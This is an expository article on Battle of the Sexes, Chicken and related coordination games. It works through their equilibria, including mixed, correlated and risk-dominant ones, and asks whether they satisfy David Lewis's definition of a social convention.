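# Battle of the Sexes and Related Coordination Games as Models of Social Convention

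## The games, and what a convention is

Battle of the Sexes is a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, and teachers have used it since to show that a situation can have more than one stable solution. Economists, philosophers and psychologists also use it and a few closely related games as simple models of how social conventions form and last. A convention is a shared practice, such as driving on one side of the road, that people keep to even though a different one would have worked.

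### The couple's evening

In Luce and Raiffa's story, a man and a woman each choose between a prize fight and a ballet without knowing the other's choice. The man prefers the fight and the woman the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about seeing their favourite show. Textbook writers who want to avoid the stereotype often substitute two concerts and call the game Bach or Stravinsky, which keeps the initials.

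Each player gets *a* from being together at their own favourite, *b* from being together at the other's favourite, and 0 from ending up apart, where *a* > *b* > 0. The man's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Woman: fight | Woman: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: fight** | *a*, *b* | 0, 0 |
| **Man: ballet** | 0, 0 | *b*, *a* |

The man and the woman are the players. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, here "fight" or "ballet". A payoff is the number a player receives in a given outcome, higher for outcomes the player likes more. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the other player does. If the woman goes to the fight, the man gets *a* by going too and 0 by going to the ballet, so his best response is the fight. If she goes to the ballet, he gets *b* by joining her and 0 otherwise, so his best response is the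 ballet. Likewise, her best response is to go wherever he goes.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is pure if no player randomises. This game has two pure equilibria, one in which both players go to the fight and one in which both go to the ballet. Going to different events is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching alone, although they would miss each other again if both switched at once.

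*Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game* (Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, 2025) goes back to the 1957 text, where the payoffs are 2, 1 and −1. Adding 1 to each gives *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and 0 for a mismatch. This doesn't affect the players' choices, because each player compares only their own payoffs with each other.

However, the zeros in the matrix do not quite match the story. A man who prefers boxing should also prefer sitting alone at the fight to sitting alone at the ballet, yet the matrix gives both evenings the same value. Luzzati and his co-authors fix this by adding the value of company to the value of the favourite show, with the other show worth nothing. If company is worth 5 and the favourite show 4, a player gets 9 for the favourite together, 5 for the other show together, 4 for the favourite alone and 0 for the other show alone. Both equilibria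 survive because company is worth more than the favourite show. If company is worth only 3, each player does better at the favourite whatever the other does, so both equilibria disappear and the two spend the evening apart.

The same paper also adds a third option, a film that each player values at 2. If each values company at 5, seeing the film together gives both a payoff of 7 and is an equilibrium that favours neither. With only two options, there is no such compromise, so one player has to give in.

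### Three relatives

If *a* and *b* are equal, the players no longer disagree, and the game is one of pure coordination. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do not care which side they take, as long as both keep left or both keep right.

| | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game and Battle of the Sexes are both coordination games, meaning that they have several equilibria and that players do best by matching their actions. An anti-coordination game also has several equilibria, but players do best by taking different actions. The most famous is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or hold course. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove and describe it as two animals contesting food. In both versions, a player can insist, which means going for the outcome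 they prefer, or yield, which means accepting the outcome the other prefers. With *a* > *c* > *b* > 0, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | *c*, *c* | *b*, *a* |
| **Player 1 insists** | *a*, *b* | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver keeps going and the other yields. The drivers crash if both keep going. Mutual yielding is tolerable, but it is not an equilibrium, because each driver would rather keep going if the other yields.

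The Battle of the Exes is much newer. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) devised it for an experiment with pairs of people, described in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. A separated couple take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they pick different shops, one of them gets the better coffee. If they pick the same shop, neither enjoys the break at all.

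| | Player 2: better shop | Player 2: lesser shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: better shop** | 0, 0 | *a*, *b* |
| **Player 1: lesser shop** | *b*, *a* | 0, 0 |

The Exes and the Sexes have different stories, but they are the same game by the standard of *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021), which treats two games as strategically equivalent if renaming the actions or rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. In both games, if one player insists and the other yields, the player who insists gets *a* and the player who yields gets *b*. Any other combination gives both players nothing.

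The names still matter to the players. The couple can coordinate by both following the instruction "Go to the ballet." But "Go to the better shop" is useless to the exes, because it sends them to the same place. They need a rule for who goes where, which requires a way to tell them apart.

### Leader, Hero, Exploiter and Martyr

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport placed these games in a larger family by keeping only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Such rankings can fill a two-by-two matrix in 576 ways, but only 78 games are distinct once those that differ only by swapping rows, columns or players are counted as one. Twelve of these look the same to both players. In *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, Rapoport (1967) set eight of the twelve aside as trivial and named the other four after what happens when one player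 moves alone from a starting point he called the natural outcome.

*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), by psychologists at the University of Haifa, restates how to find that starting point. If one action gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, the player takes it. In three of Rapoport's four games, neither player has such an action, and several outcomes are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both players. Each player then acts cautiously, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The table gives the resulting rankings.

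| Game | Nobody shifts | One shifts: the shifter gets | One shifts: the other gets | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 3 each | 4 | 2 | 1 each |
| Leader | 2 each | 4 | 3 | 1 each |
| Hero | 2 each | 3 | 4 | 1 each |
| Martyr | 2 each | 1 | 4 | 3 each |

An exploiter gains at the other player's expense. Leaders and heroes both improve things for both players, but a leader takes the larger share and a hero the smaller. A martyr suffers for the other's benefit. The martyr's game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Guyer and Rapoport (1969), in *Information effects in two mixed-motive games*, list the same four games as Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Hero and Leader, so Chicken is the exploiter's game.

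Leader and Hero are the two symmetric forms of Battle of the Sexes. Two polite people stuck at a doorway are playing Leader. Waiting is dull, colliding is worse, and whoever steps forward first does best. The couple with the repaired payoffs of 9, 5, 4 and 0 are playing Hero. If both are cautious, each goes alone to their own favourite and gets 4. If one of them gives up their favourite to join the other, that person gets 5 and the partner gets 9, so each does best by holding out while the other gives way.

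The plain matrix with zeros lies on the border between the two, since both kinds of mismatch are equally bad and a cautious player has no reason to prefer either action. The Haifa paper extends Rapoport's procedure to such ties by having each player choose the action that could yield the largest payoff. Both players then insist on their own favorite outcome, and the one who backs down is again the hero.

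The difference between Hero and Leader also shows up in how people play them. Guyer and Rapoport had pairs of inexperienced people play both games, and judged cooperation by how often a pair reached the efficient outcomes and how those outcomes were distributed between the two players. Pairs cooperated more in Hero than in Leader, and more in both games when the players could see each other's payoffs as well as their own.

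### The everyday idea of a convention

Hawkins and Goldstone describe conventions as self-sustaining and arbitrary. A convention is self-sustaining in that people keep conforming as long as they expect others to. It is arbitrary in that at least one other regularity would have been equally acceptable if everyone had coordinated on it. Mohan and Biro, in *Experimental Emergence of Conventions in Humans*, use the same two properties and add that the purpose of conventions is to help a population solve coordination problems. The philosopher David Lewis stated exact conditions for a convention in 1969.

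Driving on the right is the standard example of a convention in which everyone does the same thing. No driver who expects oncoming traffic to keep right wants to keep left, but driving on the left works well in countries where that is the convention. Other conventions, such as giving way, have people do different things. In much of continental Europe, where two roads of equal priority cross, the driver on the left waits for the driver on the right. Each driver does best to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do, and the reverse rule would prevent as many collisions.

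Both properties have counterparts in the matrices. A practice that nobody wants to abandon while everyone else keeps to it looks like a Nash equilibrium, and a practice that could have been otherwise needs a game with at least two equilibria. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, so there is nothing for a convention to select.

People do not build a convention around every coordination problem. Hawkins and Goldstone point to pedestrians in a crowded market, who work out who steps aside each time they meet rather than following a shared rule. Nor is there a fixed rule about who takes the last bite of a shared meal. Hawkins and Goldstone suspect that the stakes are part of the reason, since driving in the wrong lane can kill someone, while a mix-up on a footpath is only awkward.

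### Why a conflict of interest makes the test harder

In pure coordination games, the only difficulty is knowing what the others will do. A driver who learns which side of the road others use needs to know nothing else, and has no reason to wish they used the other side. A theory of convention for these games has to explain how players' expectations come to agree, and almost anything that draws everyone's attention to the same option can bring this about.

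Any two-player game is the sum of a common part, in which the players' payoffs are identical, and a conflict part, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Böörs and colleagues use this decomposition. In pure coordination the conflict part is zero, but in Battle of the Sexes it is not. When the couple end up together, the common part gives each of them (*a* + *b*)/2, and the conflict part adds (*a* − *b*)/2 for the one at their favourite show and subtracts the same amount from the other. With Luce and Raiffa's numbers, shifted up by 1, these amounts are 2.5 and 0.5.

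The conflict part, however small, gives the less favoured player a motive to challenge an arrangement that already works. Suppose the couple go to the ballet every week, and the man considers announcing that tonight he will go to the fight regardless. Luce and Raiffa saw that if she believes him, her best response is to go to the fight too. They also saw that an arrogant approach might cause enough resentment to change her preferences, which would change the game.

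Ignoring resentment, if the woman gives way with probability *p*, the man can expect *pa* from making the announcement and is certain of *b* if he goes quietly to the ballet. Announcing is therefore better for him whenever *p* is greater than *b*/*a*. With payoffs of 3 and 2, *p* must be greater than 2/3. With payoffs of 10 and 1, he breaks even when *p* is 1/10. In pure coordination *b*/*a* is 1, so no value of *p* makes the announcement worthwhile. The woman can also make an announcement, and if both do so and mean it, they spend the evening apart.

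The conflict also makes it harder to call these conventions arbitrary. An outsider may see no reason to prefer "always the ballet" to "always the fight", but each member of the couple prefers one of them. A theory that covers these games has to explain both why people settle on one equilibrium rather than another and why the person who gains less from it goes along.

### Efficiency, fairness and stability

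Players who meet repeatedly can do well on one measure and badly on another. A couple who always go to the ballet never miss each other, but the woman gets her preference every time. If they each toss a private coin instead, neither is favoured, but they miss each other half the time. Hawkins and Goldstone therefore score repeated play on three measures, taken from the game theorist Ken Binmore's account of what a social contract has to provide.

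Efficiency is the players' joint earnings as a share of the most they could have earned together. Fairness compares how many rounds each player got the better outcome, dividing the smaller number by the larger. It is 1 when both players get the better outcome equally often and 0 when one player gets it every time. For example, suppose a pair play ten rounds with payoffs of 3 and 2 and coordinate in eight of them. If one player gets the better outcome five times and the other three times, they earn 40 out of a possible 50, so their efficiency is 0.8 and their fairness is 0.6.

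This fairness score is based on rounds, not money. If one player got the lesser part in all ten rounds, the pair would score 0, even though that player would have earned 20 to the other's 30. The score also doesn't fall when players waste rounds by colliding. Two players who collided in eight rounds and took the better part once each would score a perfect 1.

Stability is how predictable each round's outcome is from the previous one. Hawkins and Goldstone estimate how likely each outcome is to follow the one before it, then compute the average surprisal, where the surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. Likely events have low surprisal, so a low average means stable play. Two players who strictly alternate become almost perfectly predictable, even though the better prize keeps changing hands.

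A pair's stability score depends on what the observer records. Suppose the two coffee shops are carts that swap places at random from day to day, and each ex always walks to the same corner. A record of who got the good coffee would look random, while a record of who went where would never change. Hawkins and Goldstone computed stability from both kinds of record and kept whichever result made the pair look more stable.

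## The equilibria of a single round

Battle of the Sexes has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which both players randomise. The mixed equilibrium gives the players the same expected payoff, but either would get more by giving in to the other's preference, provided the other knew.

### Deriving the mixed equilibrium

Suppose the woman goes to the ballet with probability *q* and to the fight otherwise. If the man goes to the fight, he meets her there with probability 1 − *q*, so he expects *a*(1 − *q*). If he goes to the ballet, he expects *bq*. He will only randomise if the two are equal, since otherwise he would do better to take the more rewarding action every time. This gives

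*a*(1 − *q*) = *bq*, so *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The same calculation from the woman's side gives the probability that the man goes to the fight, so in the mixed equilibrium each player insists with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and yields with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The two end up together when one insists and the other yields. Either player can be the one who insists, so the probability of this is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)². A player who insists gets *a* whenever the other yields, so each player's expected payoff is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This is always less than *b*, because *a*/(*a* + *b*) is less than 1.

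With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, each player insists on their favourite 60% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Both insist on 36% of evenings and both yield on 16%, so they meet on the remaining 48%. Each player's expected payoff is 1.2, while the player who gives in at a pure equilibrium gets 2. The players meet less often as their favourites become more valuable relative to the alternative.

| *a* | *b* | Each insists | They coordinate | Each expects |
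|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 48% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 17% | 0.91 |

There are no other equilibria. The man's best response is to insist if the woman insists less often than *a*/(*a* + *b*), and to yield if she insists more often. Hers follows the same pattern. Echenique and Edlin (2004) plot both responses for payoffs of 2 and 1, where the switch comes at 2/3. The two lines cross at three points, the two pure equilibria and the mixed one.

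### Renaming the actions

For the man, going to the fight is insisting and going to the ballet is yielding. For the woman it is the other way round. If we rename the actions accordingly, the matrix for Battle of the Sexes becomes this:

| | Woman insists | Woman yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Man insists** | 0, 0 | *a*, *b* |
| **Man yields** | *b*, *a* | 0, 0 |

The Battle of the Exes has the same matrix, with "insist" replacing "better shop" and "yield" replacing "lesser shop", so everything derived above also applies to the exes. With payoffs of 3 and 2, each ex goes to the better shop 60% of the time, and they avoid each other on 48% of days.

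The renaming leaves out what the players need to know to coordinate. Shared names for the actions are enough for the couple, but the exes need to be able to tell their roles apart. For example, they can follow the rule "whoever arrived in town first gets the better shop" only if both know who arrived first.

Suppose the players have neither and reason in exactly the same way, so that both insist with the same probability *p*. Each then has an expected payoff of (*a* + *b*)*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/2. For payoffs of 3 and 2, that maximum is 1.25. But insisting half the time is not an equilibrium. Against a partner who does so, insisting earns 1.5 on average and yielding earns 1, so each player would rather insist every time. The players have no reason to change only when both insist 60% of the time, so the mixed equilibrium is the only one available to players with nothing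 to distinguish them.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) applies the same idea to larger games. In a many-player version of rock-paper-scissors where all the actions are interchangeable, the only behaviour that respects the symmetry is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. However, the paper's definition of symmetry requires payoffs to match exactly. If two players try to name the same colour, and three otherwise interchangeable colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1 points, the definition does not count those colours as symmetric.

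### Why Chicken is a different game

Chicken differs from the renamed matrix in one cell. When both players yield, each gets *c* instead of 0, and *c* is larger than *b*. Renaming the actions cannot remove this difference, and it changes what each player wants the other to do.

In Chicken, a driver always prefers the other driver to yield, because she then gets *a* instead of 0 if she insists, and *c* instead of *b* if she yields. But an ex who has decided to go to the lesser shop wants the other to insist, because they both get nothing if they both go there. An ex who plans to yield should therefore say so, while a driver who plans to yield has a reason to keep quiet about it.

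In the mixed equilibrium, each driver insists with a probability *x* that makes the other indifferent between insisting, which earns *a*(1 − *x*), and yielding, which earns *c*(1 − *x*) + *bx*. Setting these equal gives *x* = (*a* − *c*)/(*a* − *c* + *b*), and each driver's expected payoff is *ab*/(*a* − *c* + *b*). This is more than *b* because *c* is more than *b*, so a driver would rather have both randomise than always be the one who swerves. In Battle of the Sexes, each player would rather give in than have both randomise.

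Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs for Chicken:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists with probability 1/3, so they crash with probability 1/9. Each player's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67. Mutual yielding gives the highest total payoff, 12 compared with 9 at either pure equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium.

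### Letting a shared signal decide

In the mixed equilibrium, the players often fail to meet because they randomise separately. The couple could instead toss one coin that both can see, and go to the fight on heads and the ballet on tails. They would then always meet, and each would expect (*a* + *b*)/2 before the toss. With payoffs of 3 and 2, this is 2.5, more than twice what they expect from the mixed equilibrium.

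Neither has a reason to break the rule after seeing the coin. On tails, the man knows that the woman is going to the ballet, so he gets *b* by joining her and 0 by going to the fight. On heads, the woman is in the same position. They could also both ignore the coin, since it is no use to one of them if the other ignores it.

In a correlated equilibrium, a random draw determines a suggested action for each player, and no player can gain by deviating if the others follow their suggestions. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Any public lottery over a game's Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, because each player does best to play their part in whichever equilibrium is drawn if the others play theirs.

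In Chicken, players can do better than any such lottery if each learns only their own suggestion. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, return to Aumann's original device, which he applied to a larger game containing these Chicken payoffs. Someone draws one of three equally likely cards. Player 1 learns only whether it is card A, Player 2 learns only whether it is card C, and each insists if the answer is yes.

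| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | insists | yields | 7, 2 |
| B | yields | yields | 6, 6 |
| C | yields | insists | 2, 7 |

The players never crash, and each expects a payoff of (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5. Each would expect 4.5 from a public coin toss between the two pure equilibria and 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium.

Neither player gains by disobeying if the other obeys. If the card is A, player 1 knows that player 2 will yield. Insisting pays 7 and yielding pays 6, so player 1 insists. If the card is not A, it is equally likely to be B or C, so player 2 is equally likely to yield or insist. Yielding then pays player 1 (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and insisting pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so player 1 yields. The same reasoning applies to player 2 with the cards reversed.

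The scheme depends on hiding the card from the players. If both could see card B, each would know that the other was about to yield and would rather insist. The scheme also fails if card B comes up too often. Let *z* be the probability of B, and let A and C be equally likely. As *z* rises, a player who has been asked to yield has more reason to expect the other to yield too, and obeys only if *z* is at most 1/2. At that limit, each player's expected payoff is 5.25. In Battle of the Sexes, private suggestions cannot improve on the public coin, because the coin already gives the couple their highest possible combined payoff every time.

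Aumann also argued that correlated equilibrium follows from rationality. Nash equilibrium requires each player to expect the others to play their equilibrium strategies, and he saw no obvious reason for players to expect this. He assumed only that everyone maximises their expected payoff given what they know, that this is common knowledge, and that the players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. He proved that the distribution of their actions must then be a correlated equilibrium, even if nobody has set up a coin toss or a deck of cards to coordinate them.

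Aumann's theorem depends on the players sharing the same starting probabilities. If they don't, the man can be sure that the woman will give in while she is equally sure that he will. Both then insist, which is rational given their beliefs, and each is sure of getting 3 until they end up apart. Aumann acknowledged that almost any outcome is possible if players may start from different probabilities. Even when they start from the same ones, his theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium they will play.

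### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that would select one equilibrium in every game. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, they compare equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for everyone. Payoff dominance can't decide between the couple's two pure equilibria, since each partner does better in a different one. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is safer when the players are unsure which to expect.

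In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) explains that risk dominance in a game with two players and two actions each depends on how much each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the man would lose 3 by deviating from the fight equilibrium and the woman would lose 2, for a product of 6. At the ballet equilibrium, he would lose 2 and she would lose 3, so the product is again 6.

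Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from a short list of axioms, one of which requires a tie in any symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria. Under another, making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with everything else unchanged, breaks a tie in its favour. If the woman comes to value the ballet with company at 4 instead of 3, the products are 6 for the fight and 8 for the ballet, so the ballet risk-dominates the fight.

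The same result follows from how confident each player has to be. The man will go to the fight if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance of meeting the woman there. She originally needed a 60% chance of meeting him at the fight, and now needs 67%. She also needs less confidence than before that he will be at the ballet to go there, so the ballet is now the safer choice for the couple.

Risk dominance depends on the ratio of each player's payoffs. If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the man's payoffs from his favourite and the alternative, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the woman's from hers, the fight is risk-dominant when *a*₁/*b*₁ is greater than *a*₂/*b*₂. Her favourite is risk-dominant if she prefers it to the alternative by a larger factor than he prefers his. Multiplying all of her payoffs by ten changes neither ratio, so risk dominance does not require comparing her enjoyment with his.

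Van Damme also describes a result he obtained with Hans Carlsson that gives players a reason to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their example, two people can each join a project that pays 4 if both join and 0 to anyone who joins alone, or take a safe option worth *x*, plus 1 if the other joins. Each observes *x* with a slight error. Someone who sees a very low *x* will certainly join, and someone who sees a very high *x* certainly won't. A person who sees a value close to one of these extremes has to consider that the other may have seen a more extreme one, and the same reasoning then applies to values further and further from the extremes. As a result, everyone joins when they see a value below 1.5 and stays out when they see one above it, and 1.5 is also the value of *x* at which risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other.

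On this account, a tiny difference in payoffs is enough to determine the choice. It is harder to believe that a couple would permanently settle on the ballet because one of them enjoys it slightly more, especially if neither can measure the other's enjoyment that precisely.

### The case for the mixed equilibrium

When the game is exactly symmetric, Harsanyi and Selten select the mixed equilibrium. They wanted the solution to depend only on a game's mathematical structure. On that view, a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution, and the mixed equilibrium is the only symmetric equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes.

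Few people choose how to spend an evening by randomising with 60:40 odds, but Harsanyi explained in 1973 why a mixed equilibrium doesn't require them to. As Aumann summarises the argument, each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can see, so each always has a definite best choice that looks random to the other.

For example, suppose the couple's payoffs are 3 and 2, and that each player also gets a small gain or loss from going to their own favourite, depending on their mood. This extra is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and only that player knows it. In equilibrium, each player insists on their favourite whenever the extra is above about −0.02, which happens 59.6% of the time. As the range of moods narrows, this figure approaches 60%, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, although neither player randomizes.

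In *Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria*, Myerson and Weibull (2015) reject the mixed equilibrium for familiar situations but accept that it may be a reasonable prediction when rational people play once, with no shared culture or history. They point out that rationality alone rules out nothing in such a game. The man may insist because he expects the woman to yield, or yield because he expects her to insist, and he can find a consistent story for either expectation.

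### The case against it

In the mixed equilibrium, neither player has a reason of their own to randomise in the right proportions. If the woman insists 60% of the time, the man expects 1.2 from either event, so he would do as well by going to the fight every week. As Aumann puts it, he randomises only to keep her from changing her behaviour. Harsanyi's moods would give each player a reason, but only if moods of the right kind exist and each player has an accurate idea of how the other's vary.

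The mixed equilibrium also responds strangely to changes in payoffs, in that the couple meets at the ballet less often when the woman likes it more. Suppose again that her payoff from the ballet with company rises from 3 to 4. To keep her indifferent, the man must insist 67% of the time instead of 60%, while she insists exactly as often as before. The chance that they meet at the ballet falls from 24% to 20%, and the chance that they meet at the fight rises from 24% to 27%.

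A small departure from the mixed equilibrium is enough to upset it. If the woman insists 59% of the time, the man does best to always insist, and once he does, she does best to always yield. If she insists 61% of the time, he does best to always yield, which makes it best for her to always insist. McLennan writes that economists generally reject equilibria that are plainly unstable, and gives the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes as an example.

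The standard refinements of Nash equilibrium, which game theorists devised to remove implausible equilibria, do not exclude the mixed equilibrium. Selten's perfect equilibrium, for instance, requires that players keep to their strategies even if the others might occasionally take an unused action by mistake. The mixed equilibrium meets this requirement automatically because players already use every action.

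Kalai and Samet (1984), in *Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games*, proposed a test that the mixed equilibrium fails. A set of strategies absorbs small disturbances if every player still has a best response within the set when play strays slightly outside it. An equilibrium is persistent if it belongs to a set of this kind that contains no smaller one. "Both go to the fight" forms such a set on its own, because each player will still go if the other is almost certain to be there. Near the mixed equilibrium, best responses jump between always insisting and always yielding, so a set that absorbs disturbances there must include every strategy in the game. That set contains the two smaller sets around the pure equilibria, so the mixed equilibrium is not persistent. Kalai and Samet's own example, which they call Battle of the Sexes, has no conflict of interest because it gives both players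 a payoff of 1 for matching, but the argument also holds with unequal payoffs.

Myerson and Weibull start from conventions instead. They imagine a large population in which most people consider only the conventional actions and a few consider others. A set of actions can serve as a convention if nobody could do better outside it when nearly everyone keeps to it. Their settled equilibria use only actions from a smallest such set. "Fight for both" and "ballet for both" are each a smallest set, so the mixed equilibrium, which uses all the actions, is not settled. In *Nash blocks*, Wikman (2021) later proposed a related test that requires the set to contain every best response to the equilibria of the game restricted to it.

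The two approaches give different results after a change that should not matter. In the version where both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, one of the mismatches can be replaced with a fair bet in which one player wins 2 from the other, so that its average value to each player is still 0. Myerson and Weibull show that the mixed equilibrium then becomes persistent but is still not settled.

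Roger Myerson argued that people seldom play a game in isolation. In *On Sustainable Equilibria*, Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020) develop his idea that an equilibrium is sustainable if it could be the norm in some society where the game is familiar. Formally, they call an equilibrium sustainable if it can be made the game's only equilibrium by adding actions that are worse than the existing ones for anyone who expects that equilibrium. They use the couple's payoffs of 3 and 2 and give each player one extra action.

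| | Woman: fight | Woman: ballet | Woman: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Man: fight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Man: ballet** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Man: new** | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each partner's new action gives a higher payoff than the ballet whatever the other does, so neither will choose the ballet. With the ballet ruled out, each does better at the fight than with the new action, so going to the fight together is the only equilibrium left. A similar pair of actions would make going to the ballet together the only equilibrium. Govindan and colleagues prove that no added actions can do this for the mixed equilibrium. The test therefore excludes the mixed equilibrium but doesn't determine which of the two pure equilibria the couple will play.

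The stability of the mixed equilibrium also depends on whether the players have distinct roles. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, calls an equilibrium learnable if players return to it after a small disturbance under at least one process that always moves them towards higher payoffs. In a coordination game played within a single population, the mixed equilibrium is not learnable. In the exes' game, it is learnable if the players come from a single population and cannot tell their roles apart. Insisting has the higher payoff when fewer than 60% of people insist, and yielding does when more than 60% insist, so the share who insist moves back towards 60%.

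Van Damme thinks that a theory can coherently ignore context or use it, but that the two approaches are incompatible. They lead to different solutions when one player can opt out. In a version that Myerson and Weibull analyse, player 1 can either stay out and receive 2 or enter a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium, which would give player 1 only 0.75, so player 1 stays out. If player 1 enters anyway, player 2 has to conclude that it was a mistake. Other theorists reason that player 1 would give up a certain 2 only in the hope of getting 3. Player 2 should therefore infer that player 1 will play for 3, and settle for 1. If player 2 could opt out instead, the same reasoning would select player 2's preferred equilibrium.

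## Which of these equilibria count as conventions

A couple who end up at the same show have reached an equilibrium, but they may have met by luck. David Lewis set out what else a convention requires in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts that Lewis started from Thomas Schelling's games of pure coordination, so it is not obvious that his definition covers games in which the players prefer different equilibria.

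### Lewis's definition

Lewis considers a group of people who face the same kind of situation again and again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he counts a regularity in their behaviour as a convention if the following are true and common knowledge in the group:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions.
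4. If at least all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last person conform too.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

The third condition requires that interests largely coincide, and the fifth makes a convention arbitrary. The fourth is stricter than Nash equilibrium, in which no player would have done better by acting differently. In what Lewis calls a coordination equilibrium, no player would have done better if any one person, including themselves, had acted differently. Coleman, in *Lewis's Notion of a Convention*, adds that such an equilibrium is "proper" if everyone strictly prefers it to any outcome that one person could bring about by acting differently. Lewis's final definition requires only that almost everyone conform almost every time.

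Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each partner goes to the ballet every week because each thinks the other goes out of blind habit. They always meet, but both are wrong about why the other goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that Lewis would not call this a convention, because he thought people who share a convention must have correct beliefs about each other.

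This requirement is demanding for a large population. Coleman objects that experienced drivers keep to the right without thinking about what anyone expects, yet it would be odd to say they are not following a convention.

### Testing the equilibria

The table starts from an equilibrium in which player 1 insists and player 2 yields, then changes one player's action at a time. It uses the couple's payoffs of 3 and 2, their repaired payoffs of 9, 5, 4 and 0, and Aumann's payoffs for Chicken.

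| Game | At the equilibrium | Player 1 yields instead | Player 2 insists instead | Coordination equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes or Exes | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes, repaired | 9, 5 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | Yes |
| Chicken | 7, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | No |

In Battle of the Sexes and the Battle of the Exes, if either player alone had chosen differently, both would have been worse off. The woman may wish they had both gone to the ballet, but for that both players would have had to choose differently. In Chicken, a different choice by one driver can be enough to make the other better off. The driver who swerves gets 2, but would have got 6 if the other had swerved as well.

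The mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes doesn't count as a convention either. Each player's expected payoff is 1.2, but the woman's would rise to 1.8 if the man always yielded and she still insisted on her preferred option 60% of the time.

One of Lewis's own examples can have the same payoffs as the Battle of the Exes. Two people are talking on the phone when the line drops. They stay disconnected if both wait, or if both call back and get a busy signal. When calls cost money, each would rather wait for the other to call. Lepore and Stone recount in *David Lewis on Convention* that the rule in Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, was that the original caller redialled.

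Lewis's requirement that the players have "approximately" the same preferences is harder to apply, because he gives no threshold. Payoffs of 3 and 2 might satisfy it and payoffs of 10 and 1 probably would not, although both games have the same coordination equilibria.

Coleman explains the purpose of requiring similar preferences with a game in which one player's best outcome is not an equilibrium. That player can lead the other to expect one action, then profit by taking a different one. This cannot happen in Battle of the Sexes, because each player's best outcome is an equilibrium and neither player gains from a mismatch. Coleman's reason for the requirement therefore does not justify excluding even the couple with payoffs of 10 and 1.

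### Property and priority

The economist Robert Sugden thinks Lewis's definition leaves out some of the most important conventions. In *Property* (2005), he takes up David Hume's claim that the law of property is at root a convention that arose gradually, and asks whether self-interested people could arrive at rules of property without formal law.

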